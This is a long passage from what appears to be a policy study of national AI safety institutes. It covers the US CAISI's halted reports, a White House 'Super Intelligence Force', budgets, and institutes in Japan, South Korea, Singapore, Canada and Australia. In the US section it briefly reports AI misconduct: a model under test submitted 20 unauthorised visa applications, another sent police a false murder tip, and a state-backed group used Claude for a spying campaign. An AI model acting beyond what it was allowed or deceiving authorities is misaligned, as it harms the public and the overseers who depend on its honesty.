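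On the same day Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on companies, though it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. By the next afternoon NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name did not weaken the centre, and it is hard to see what policy goal it served. The obvious explanation is that the president liked the phrase. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who still used the old term "THE ENEMY".

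The new Super Intelligence Force mattered more. Trump announced it on 4 October as a body to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, reporting directly to him and Wiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that they would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

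Five days later the Force had its first public test. Anthropic told it about several incidents, including one in which a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none, and an official there said that nobody had hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The Force declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company but did not say what would happen to a company that did not report one, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

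In 2025 Lutnick promised that CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. Anthropic may have contacted the centre about these incidents as well, but the Force answered in public and set the terms. The Force adopted a formal charter the following week, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. They did not say publicly which office it was or whether anyone there had tried to change a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

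At a meeting on 12 November, members of the Force discussed how to encourage companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relayed a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official said that Lutnick, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had also discussed testing models before release under the June order. If so, the Commerce Department still had a say in pre-release testing.

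The Force met the companies again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones CNA reported includes a role for CAISI. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, had already asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays if the companies hire their own evaluators.

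### What the players wanted

The table summarizes what is known or can reasonably be inferred about the main players. Much of the information on Cairncross's and Bessent's aims comes from unnamed officials.

| Player | What they wanted | What power they had |
|---|---|---|
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | More weight for national security in testing and, some officials thought, more control over it | A White House post, and a place among those the NSA consults |
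| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | More weight for security, but also an end to the ban on Anthropic's models | Joint charge of the June testing scheme, and influence with Trump |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Unclear in 2026 | Formal control of CAISI and of export controls, but only a consulting role under the June order |
| David Sacks and like-minded advisers | Testing that would not delay releases, whoever did it | Influence with Trump, but no agency of their own |
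| NSA and CISA | No stated position | Secret knowledge of cyberattacks; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| House science committee | A permanent centre with more money | A vote on the bill, but no control over appropriations |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI | Lobbying, and the right to refuse voluntary tests |
| Anthropic | Presumably an end to the export controls | The same right to refuse, but bad relations with the White House |

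In the week of the June order, OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could carry out sophisticated tests and had good relations with the leading companies. Unnamed people told the Journal that OpenAI was also making the case to officials in private.

This support may have been self-interested. OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024, and the centre could not block a product's release. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. A company in that position would prefer testers it knew, in a civilian agency whose department promotes business. Anthropic had a similar interest in theory, and its relationship with CAISI also dated from the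 Biden years. But the reports of lobbying name only OpenAI, and Anthropic's backing might have done the centre more harm than good because the administration had just dismissed a former Anthropic researcher.

Both camps in the White House could accept a deal that left out CAISI, because neither needed it. The order put security officials in charge, as Cairncross and Bessent wanted. It also made testing voluntary and limited it to a month, which suited Sacks, who wanted to avoid delays. Nobody has described such a deal, so this is an inference from the order's text and what each side reportedly wanted.

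Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had the most obvious reason to object, because the order took work from his department and gave it to others. No public account shows whether he fought for the centre or gave it up. He also controlled export policy, and in June the fight over Anthropic may have mattered more to him than the reports of a very small office. Officials who saw him during those weeks could say whether he objected.

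### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million, and comparisons put it at one-eighth to one-sixth of Britain's. The estimates differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that the centre receives each year, while Transformer added $5 million a year from a $10 million loan that covers two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology.

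The British institute's £66 million a year is roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That amount can serve as a benchmark for the proposals before Congress.

| Measure of CAISI's money | Amount a year | British budget as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Regular funding and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 4.4 |
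| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million, if the sum is for one year | 0.9 |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches the second row. The Associated Press's "one-eighth" is slightly below the ratio in the first row and would be exact if the British budget were $80 million. The $15 million figure better reflects what the centre could spend in 2026, while the $10 million figure shows what Congress was willing to give it each year. With either figure, funding explains little about why the centre lost its public voice, because it had published reports with the same $10 million in 2024 and 2025 and had the loan as well in 2026.

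Both proposals would establish the centre in law. The more modest one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing tasks into statute and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency. The House science committee approved the bill in June.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is more ambitious and covers many AI issues. It would take CAISI out of NIST and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override many state laws on AI, which most Democrats thought went too far. By July it had almost no chance of passing in that Congress, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

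Some members of the science committee wanted the smaller bill to authorise closer to $100 million. Two unnamed people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that these members could not introduce their amendments. Congress usually authorises a programme in one act and provides the money in another. Under a procedural rule, a bill could not authorise more for the centre than the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The science committee put the full $20 million in its bill.

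The ceiling is evidence for the organisational-routines account. A rule that had nothing to do with AI limited legislators who had seen the danger and wanted to spend more. The rule helps explain why, after a frightening spring, they proposed doubling a very small budget instead of multiplying it by ten. It is only part of the explanation, because the appropriators could have raised the ceiling if enough people had pressed them. Even if the bill passed, it would only permit the $20 million, and the appropriators would still have to provide it.

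Democrats won majorities in the November midterm elections. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that they would investigate the AI companies. They will also be able to call officials to testify about the halt to CAISI's reports, which gives the August questions more force. But the new members do not take their seats until January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. The centre's supporters will still have no control over the people who run it.

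Transformer argued that the smaller bill would protect the centre from being abolished and help it recruit. But the White House left the centre in place, and officials replaced its director and told it to stop publishing. A statute would not prevent those actions unless it expressly prohibited them.

### The case for testing in secret

If the rational-policy account is right, new evidence of danger should lead governments to give testing more money or authority. In a sense, this happened. Models such as Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and within two months of Mythos appearing, Trump had ordered a new testing scheme led by agencies that specialise in cyberattacks. The government may have strengthened testing even though it weakened one of the bodies that does it.

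Secrecy has advantages for this work. A public report on how a model breaks into computers might help someone do the same. Secrecy also keeps developers from training a model to pass the tests, as the British institute had feared they might. The NSA knows attack methods that it could not share with a civilian office. Officials might also have wanted to pause publication during the summer so that two agencies did not issue different verdicts on the same model.

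The halt was broader than this argument justifies. The benchmark in the June order covers only cyber capabilities, but officials stopped all of CAISI's public assessments of models. The centre also tested for biological and chemical risks, and its reports in late 2025 had been about Chinese models, which the administration had been eager to criticise. The order allows officials to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. Britain's institute works closely with the country's intelligence agencies and still published findings on Mythos within a week, so a government can keep some work secret and still publish findings.

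Officials said the halt would last while they implemented the order. They said they had finished the testing framework in August, and the centre was still publishing nothing in November. Implementation may involve more than the framework, but the longer the halt lasts, the less it looks like a temporary precaution.

The Federation of American Scientists objected instead to the lack of outside checks. Under the June order, the NSA helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it, so there may be no independent expert in a position to notice if its benchmark is badly designed. The Federation proposed that the evaluations be assessed by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while agencies with security clearance would keep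 the final decision. The Federation admitted that this would take extra time and resources. Its plan keeps the secret parts secret, which suggests that the government could have had most of the benefits of classified testing without excluding civilian experts.

Secret tests of hacking ability also miss part of the danger. The model that filled in visa forms did something nobody had authorised, without needing to hack anything. A test of what a model can do may not reveal what it will do when left alone. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. A tester who asks an agent to book a flight and checks only that it booked the right one may miss a serious mistake along the way. A standards agency is well suited to developing methods for such tests, and outside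 researchers could improve the methods if the agency published them.

A document written before June that identified a danger in CAISI's reports would make the rational-policy account much more plausible. So would proof that the government had given the NSA more people and money for testing models, or that a classified result had changed a decision about a release. If CAISI resumed its reports on Chinese models and biological risks and withheld only the cyber results, the halt would look like a precaution that had temporarily gone too far. Much of this evidence would be classified, so its absence from the public record counts only slightly against the account.

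### Who decided, and who carried on

Routines help explain why some things changed little. CAISI kept testing models through all the changes in leadership, and its regular funding stayed the same. In July it still had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Routines also help explain why the new tests are secret. Intelligence agencies routinely classify their work, so once Trump had chosen the NSA, secrecy was likely whether or not anyone had weighed the arguments for it.

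But they do not explain the loss of CAISI's own reports. NIST habitually publishes its work, and on the organisational account that habit should fade over years. Instead, CAISI stopped publishing about a week after Trump signed an order that does not mention the centre. If the National Cyber Director had not minded what CAISI published, the NSA would still have kept its results secret under the same order, but CAISI would probably have gone on issuing reports about DeepSeek.

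The bargaining account therefore fits the halt best, and it also fits Burns's removal. It explains how evidence of danger could weaken the body that tests for it. While AI testing seemed a minor technical matter, few powerful people wanted to control it. Mythos made it a question of national security, and White House and cabinet officials began to compete for it. Fall could tell them what a model could do, but he was at least two levels below the commerce secretary, who was himself losing influence.

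This explanation depends heavily on one newspaper's unnamed sources for Cairncross's role. Without them, the order would still show that the NSA had gained authority and CAISI had gained none, but almost anyone in the White House could have been responsible for the halt. Cairncross may also have believed that publication was dangerous. He may have wanted control of the programme because he thought others would run it badly, and the reports do not distinguish that motive from ambition.

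Krasner's argument about attentive presidents applies mainly to the autumn. Trump chose the new name and the people who lead the Force. Nothing published so far shows that he took an interest in CAISI's reports in June, so his subordinates could probably decide among themselves what to do with them. The reports did not resume when he later paid attention to AI. According to the two former officials, that attention was followed by a request that the centre's staff answer to the White House. By then, officials outside the centre had been holding back its results for five months.

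## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada: adopting a model set by others

Other governments copied the British and American institutes while officials in those two countries were still working out what the institutes should do. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre that May, and Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November. None of the four countries had a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they had few frontier models of their own to test.

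| Country | First announced | Opened | Host organisation | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Executive decision |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Redesignated May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Executive decision |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Federal industry department | Executive decision |
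| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |

### How a policy spreads

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how smoking restrictions spread among 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000. A city might learn from places that had already tried a restriction, compete with its neighbours for customers, imitate a larger city, or respond to pressure from its state government. Imitation differs from learning because the government pays attention to who adopted a policy rather than what it achieved. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms, though the effect of imitation soon faded.

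In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that when organisations are unsure what works, they copy ones that others respect, because the resemblance makes them look legitimate whether or not it improves their results. They also thought organisations become alike because they face pressure from those they depend on and because their staff have had the same professional training.

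The first followers could hardly have learned from results. When Japan's prime minister decided in December 2023 to create an institute, the British one was seven weeks old and the American one had not started work. Japan could have studied how Britain recruited researchers for its taskforce, but nobody yet knew whether an institute made AI safer.

A government can still learn about a design before there are results. It would probably compare several designs, choose one that fitted its needs, and revise it as evidence came in. A government that mainly wanted legitimacy would settle the institute's name and foreign partners before its work. A government responding to competition would be concerned about markets or who writes the standards. Only another government or a company that can withhold something valuable can pressure a government to adopt a design.

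### A 25-minute meeting in Tokyo

Japan had already started the Hiroshima AI Process as chair of the G7 in 2023, which produced a code of conduct for developers. At a meeting of his AI Strategy Council on 21 December that year, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the instruction to set up an institute. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the meeting lasted 25 minutes. Its agenda covered the Hiroshima process, guidelines for business and the council's future topics, but did not list an institute.

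The institute, now known as J-AISI, opened eight weeks later. The economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024) gave growing international interest in AI safety as the reason. The founding paper, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), said Japan was creating a body "as in the US and UK" and gave a provisional list of its tasks: studying safety standards, examining test methods and working with foreign institutes, including the British and American ones.

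Japan's decision looks more like imitation than learning, since it settled the institute's name and foreign partners before deciding what work the institute would do. But Japan also had a practical use for technical staff. CSIS noted that the G7 code called for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without defining either term, and someone had to turn those words into tests. Kishida may have wanted both to keep up with Britain and to make his own code usable.

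Officials have since described the founding in different ways. J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), a Japanese slide deck, credits both the Hiroshima process and the British summit. In its English slides, J-AISI (2026) mentions only the Hiroshima process. The summit may have been left out to save space, but a government that wants to be seen as a leader has little reason to advertise a foreign model.

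### Twelve ministries and a borrowed staff

The Cabinet Office coordinates policy on the institute, but the secretariat is inside IPA, an agency under the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency. Many ministries already had a share of AI policy. A Cabinet Office (2024) list attributes the Hiroshima process to the foreign and communications ministries, and the guidelines for business to the communications and economy ministries. The ministries first met to discuss the institute on 29 February 2024, in a 35-minute meeting attended by 22 people, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later, bringing the total to twelve.

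Both of the institute's leaders had other jobs. The director, Akiko Murakami, was also an executive at the insurer Sompo. The secretary-general, Kenji Hiramoto, also ran IPA's digital infrastructure centre, according to an earlier set of J-AISI slides, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024). He had previously advised METI on information technology and led data strategy at the Digital Agency.

The institute's output fits the organisational-routines account. IPA had long published security advice and skill standards for companies, and the institute mainly published guides for them too. These guides covered safety evaluation, red-teaming, incidents, the job of a chief AI officer and, in keeping with Hiramoto's background, data quality. The institute also helped METI update the guidelines for business, which were older than the institute.

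J-AISI's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes drawbacks of this arrangement. The institute is a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. It had about 30 staff, some part-time, and limits on civil servants' pay made recruitment hard. Its layers of governance also made it difficult to respond quickly.

The Cabinet Office was harsher a week later in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), its draft plan for strengthening the institute. It concluded that J-AISI could not yet evaluate models or build testing tools itself. A national research institute had made one of J-AISI's datasets, and contractors including the electronics company NEC had built a testing tool released under J-AISI's name. J-AISI did not look for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions in AI systems. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money,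 and wrote that the institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

### Sixty people, a hundred or two hundred

On 19 December 2025 a panel of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for the institute to double its staff to 60 as a first step, using the British institute as a benchmark. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200, which she described as the British level. In its April 2026 roadmap, the Cabinet Office planned for 60 staff within about a year and 100 by fiscal 2028.

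Takaichi was copying the size of the British institute, which was itself uncertain. The Cabinet Office counted more than 200 people there, 90 of them specialists, while a press report in May 2026 put the total at roughly 100. But the Cabinet Office also compared how Britain and the United States build expertise inside government, how the EU uses law, and how Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and researchers. It then proposed combining the best of each. This is much closer to learning than anything in the founding paper.

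The institute's funding grew faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, about $2.5 million at the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥150 to the dollar. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it, 23 times as much. Some of that was for outside research on robots that work alongside people. A supplementary budget does not guarantee the same sum in later years, which is why the party panel had asked for a steady grant.

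Takaichi had known the institute from the start, having attended the December 2023 meeting as science minister and opened the first meeting of the ministries two months later. Under the bargaining account, an institute should do well when an early supporter becomes head of government. Takaichi did become head of government and may fit this account, though attending two meetings does not prove that she was already a supporter.

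Some evidence also supports the rational-policy account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to run most of a spying campaign, with people doing 10 to 20 per cent of the work. The Cabinet Office included this in its background material for the plan. Takaichi gave her order a month after Anthropic's report, though she mentioned public anxiety about AI safety rather than any particular attack. In the summer of 2026 the government revised the national AI plan it had adopted in December. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the officials who drafted the revision had models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind and wanted closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

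Takaichi had told ministers to do everything necessary for AI security, but the institute's existing work influenced how officials carried out the order. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute 13 people. It provisionally assigned only three of them to security. The largest group, of five, would work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as healthcare and robotics, which was the kind of work J-AISI already did. The institute was also hiring researchers directly, so these 13 were not all of the new staff. By July it had reorganised its six teams into three, one of which combined evaluation and research.

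### Who should own the institute

The party panel also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute with METI, and wanted both to fund it. This is the clearest sign of a contest between ministries. The existing funding route was indirect for one project. According to a Cabinet Office funding plan, the Cabinet Office transferred money to METI, which passed it to IPA as a grant, and IPA used it to pay contractors.

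Sharing responsibility would require amending the law, and in April the Cabinet Office wrote that it needed to consider the question that spring. In July the secretariat was still inside IPA under METI and the Digital Agency. J-AISI has no statute of its own, but the rules governing its host make it harder for another ministry to share control.

The Cabinet Office's criticism deserves some caution, because the office that wrote it stood to gain from a change. But J-AISI's managers had made similar complaints about staff and governance, so rivalry does not explain all of it. METI's view would help show whether there was a real conflict. The ministry may have resisted sharing control, or it may have welcomed help with the funding.

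Japan's AI Act of 2025 did little to increase the institute's influence over companies, as it has no penalties (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). Under the April plan, the institute would provide technical help when the government uses the act to investigate deepfakes, infringement of intellectual property or discrimination in hiring. The Japanese institute was taking on more work on bias while the British institute was moving away from the subject.

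Access to unreleased models was another gap. The party panel wanted developers around the world to ask J-AISI to test their models before release. The institute had signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive visited Takaichi. The Cabinet Office's summary of it lists sharing information, working together on testing tools and discussing future technology, but does not mention early access. The roadmap still described testing partner companies' new products as a plan.

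### Seoul and the value of a seat

The second AI summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, gave governments another reason to have an institute. Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. They agreed to make their institutes' work compatible and to develop a common understanding of AI safety. The statement suggested that they might share research, information and tests, but did not commit them to any of these. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched an international network of institutes at the summit.

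A government with an institute had an obvious person to send to the network's meetings. Araujo and colleagues observed that countries had used each of the first two summits to announce news about their institutes. This pattern fits South Korea, which announced its plan at the Seoul summit, and Singapore, which designated its centre the same month. It fits Japan and Canada less well, because Japan's institute was already three months old by then and Canada had in April promised money for one.

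A country did not need an institute to join the network. Kenya became a founding member without having said whether it would create one, and South Korea's institute had not yet opened when the network first met in San Francisco that November. The prospect of membership can therefore explain why a government wanted a recognisable counterpart to the British and American bodies, but membership did not require one.

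These countries faced only mild pressure to join the network. CSIS openly recommended it as a way to extend American leadership, and most of the companies whose models the members wanted to test were American, but the United States had more benefits to offer than threats to make. Membership gave smaller institutes information and partners they could not get alone, and it suited their skills. In a joint exercise that the network reported in 2025, members tested how well methods of evaluating models worked across different languages. Japanese or Korean testers can do some of this work better than colleagues in London.

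Competition over standards was probably a stronger motive in Tokyo. A country without a leading AI developer can still influence the tests that foreign products have to pass. The Cabinet Office wanted a bigger institute so that Japan could lead international rule-making, and members of J-AISI's standards team helped run Japan's national committee for international work on AI standards. The institute's annual report describes research on certification as part of a "winning scenario for Japan".

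### South Korea: an institute before its law

유, 노 and colleagues, of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, described how Britain, the United States and Japan had founded institutes and agreed to cooperate on tests, staff exchanges and standards. South Korea then made its own plan official at the Seoul summit, where it would have been awkward for the host to praise other countries' institutes without having one. This suggests that South Korea was imitating those countries, though it does not rule out a real interest in testing.

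South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a government-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications research. Before it opened, CSIS expected the newer institutes to be about as large as the established ones, which mostly had 20 to 30 staff and about $10 million a year. The Korean institute's work seems to suit its host. In October 2026 it held a first joint technical workshop with J-AISI, which 30 people attended over two days. According to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), the Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

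South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows, but does not require, the minister of science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute. The institute's listed tasks include analysing risks, researching policy, evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating internationally. Article 32 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the institute supports that work. Unlike the British, American and Japanese institutes, it is therefore connected to binding rules, though the ministry enforces those rules.

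Because the statute says "may", a minister who stopped operating the institute would not obviously break the law. The act sets no minimum for the institute's budget or staff, does not make it independent of the ministry, and does not guarantee that it can publish its findings. It does give the institute a recognised list of duties, which a minister would find embarrassing to abandon, but this is weaker protection than a duty to maintain the institute.

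The act also cannot explain the institute's first budget, because the government had opened the institute before the vote. If the institute's funding rose in 2026 by more than that of ETRI's other units, that would be evidence of a later effect. A statute does not seem necessary for growth, since Japan's J-AISI got its largest increase without one.

Under the act, only one minister controls the Korean institute, while twelve Japanese ministries take part in J-AISI's work, so open rivalry between ministries is less likely in South Korea once the law is in place. Other Korean ministries may have wanted a share of control before then, and the best way to find out would be an account of how officials drafted Article 12. On present evidence, South Korea seems to have adopted a model it was helping to promote as a summit host, and then given the work to a laboratory that could do it.

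### Singapore and Canada

In 2024, Singapore designated an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre had received about $37 million two years earlier. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had really become comparable to other AI safety institutes. Of the four countries' decisions, Singapore's best fits the idea of relabelling existing work as an AI safety institute.

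The institute later did more work under its new label. In 2025 it published reports on the network's joint testing exercises and hosted an event with J-AISI alongside one of the network's meetings. Singapore also runs an international red-teaming challenge, in which J-AISI has taken part. For a small country, redesignating a working research centre can be a deliberate choice as well as a relabelling, and it gave Singapore a place in the network without the cost or delay of building a new institute.

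Canada first promised its institute in April 2024, when the deputy prime minister announced C$50 million for it in a speech titled "Securing Canada's AI Advantage". The title suggests that the government saw testing as part of its plan for the AI industry. Unlike the American institute's first funding, the money was set aside specifically for the institute. This is some evidence of a deliberate choice, but it does not show whether ministers compared a new institute with other ways of spending the money.

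Justin Trudeau, the prime minister at the time, left office in March 2025, and Mark Carney replaced him. The network met in Vancouver that July, and on 30 July the Canadian and British institutes announced a fund of about ¥3 billion, or $20 million, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Canada was still in the network in July 2026. This suggests that the institute did not depend on Trudeau's circle, because if it had, it should have started to lose money, tasks or partners after he left.

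Canada's change of prime minister was an easier test for its institute than the one the British institute faced in 2024, because Carney belonged to the same party as Trudeau, who had already promised the money. The institute may have survived because the new government kept the same goals, or because the department simply carried on. Its survival does show that it did not need Trudeau to remain prime minister, at least during Carney's first year and a half in office.

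### A name the followers kept

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing both "safety" and "institutes". Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own bodies. The United States had started the network, but by July 2026 Britain was coordinating it.

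Japan and South Korea still used "safety" in their institutes' names in 2026, after Britain and the United States had dropped it. In April the Japanese Cabinet Office told other ministries that the British institute had moved towards security and the American one towards competitiveness and national security. It planned to have J-AISI test whether models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. Japan was therefore following the leaders' work while keeping the old name. A government imitating them for legitimacy would be more likely to copy the name than the work. The old name was also still useful in Japan, where Takaichi had justified a larger institute by pointing to people's worries about whether AI was safe.

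## Australia, Germany and Italy: governments that signed a pledge and waited

Australia, Germany and Italy also signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, when none of them had an AI safety institute. Eighteen months later, Australia announced one, a week before it shelved its plans for binding rules on high-risk AI. Germany and Italy did not join the international network in their own right when it first met in November 2024, and their reasons are unknown.

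Australia, Germany and Italy heard the same arguments at the Seoul summit as Canada and South Korea, which had both opened institutes by the end of 2024. Looking only at the countries that opened institutes makes the summit seem more persuasive than it was. Australia became a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes without having one, so it could still send officials to the meetings.

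### Eighteen months in Canberra

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said on 25 November 2025 that Australia had committed at Seoul to establishing an institute, according to the transcript *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Ayres, 2025). For most of the time since Seoul, the responsible minister had been Ed Husic, who was working on AI regulation instead. The government had been consulting on regulation since March 2022. After a discussion paper in 2023, it promised to "consider mandatory safeguards" for AI in high-risk settings, according to an internal brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). Husic then proposed a voluntary standard and ten mandatory "guardrails", which he planned to put into a separate act. He told journalists that the standard would build trust and increase the use of AI, which an industry body thought could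 be worth up to A$115 billion by 2030.

Husic could have pursued an institute alongside the guardrails, which would have bound companies that build or use AI in high-risk settings. No public evidence shows that he opposed an institute. His attention was on the guardrails, but that doesn't explain why the institute had to wait.

His department was also slowly putting together an advisory body to give the government independent advice from industry, universities and civil society. Officials spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 narrowing almost 300 applicants to 12. Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it* reported that the government abandoned the body in late 2025 and announced the institute instead. The institute is staffed by civil servants. Startup Daily reported that the department told a senator it would rely on the institute and on "existing mechanisms and targeted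 consultations".

The organisational-routines account explains part of this delay. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources knew how to run consultations and appoint committees, but it had no laboratory for testing frontier models. Australia went eighteen months without a named institute or a team of testers, though the department was doing some of an institute's other work. By November 2025 some of its staff were already monitoring risks and harms and representing Australia in the network, according to the briefing to ministers in its *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026).

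ABC News (2026) reported that Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election in a deal between factions of the governing Labor Party. Tim Ayres became industry minister and announced the institute six months later. Under the bargaining account, a change of minister can make such a difference, but nobody has shown that Ayres wanted an institute more than Husic did. Ayres also had an occasion for the announcement, which fell in National AI Week, shortly before the mid-year budget update and a National AI Plan were due in December.

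### A branch of the industry department

Ayres had promised that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". The budget update gave it A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year after that. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, put the funding of Singapore's institute at around A$11 million a year and Canada's at A$50 million over five years. The British institute gets £66 million a year, or about A$125 million at A$1.90 to the pound, which is roughly 17 times the Australian figure.

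Australia's institute is a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. It has one team each for looking for emerging risks, testing models, advising agencies and dealing with regulators. When the government announced the institute, it promised that the institute would be able to ensure AI companies complied with Australian law, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (2025). Three months later, officials told Charlton that it was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. It could help regulators spot breaches but not act on them itself.

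The department set up the institute using its ordinary procedures. It recruited under public service rules, bought computer systems under the government's procurement rules, and warned ministers that work would slow over the summer holidays. Britain's taskforce had begun with much less procedure. The department also decided to share the institute's findings with industry and the public mainly through the National AI Centre, which already had the contacts.

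Officials planned to begin testing frontier models by 30 April 2026. In May the department said that Kate Conroy, its new general manager for AI governance, was leading a team still "working to establish" the institute, according to ABC News (2026). Conroy had a background in AI ethics and autonomous systems, and she kept a role at the Royal Australian Air Force. When the government announced the institute, the researcher Michael Noetel called for a leader who focused on frontier AI, had "credibility in Silicon Valley" and could negotiate with companies for access. His comment appeared in a campaign group's press release, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (EIN Presswire, 2025).

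The institute found partners quickly. On 25 May Charlton and his British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, signed an agreement under which the two institutes would share information on frontier models and could exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. By July the Australian institute was working with the Gradient Institute, a research body, to study what happens when AI agents interact. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on keeping AI systems in line with their users' goals, ADM+S reported. Joint research is a sensible way for a team of this size to start, but it does not replace access to unreleased models.

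### Instead of a law, or alongside one?

The Australian government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and put the ten guardrails on hold. Officials had told ministers that the institute would be a key element of Australia's regulatory approach. The government thus presented the institute as taking the guardrails' place, but it cannot replace them because it has no power to require companies to do anything. Under the guardrails, a company that used AI to screen job applicants, for example, might have had duties.

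Ministers described the institute as an addition to existing law. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) lists it next to the "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". Charlton argued that any rules made in 2025 would be out of date within six to twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. That is a good reason to employ experts but a weaker reason to drop the guardrails, because a general duty to test a product or report a failure does not go out of date as fast as a technical limit. In March 2025, hundreds of experts and members of the public had asked for both an institute and guardrails.

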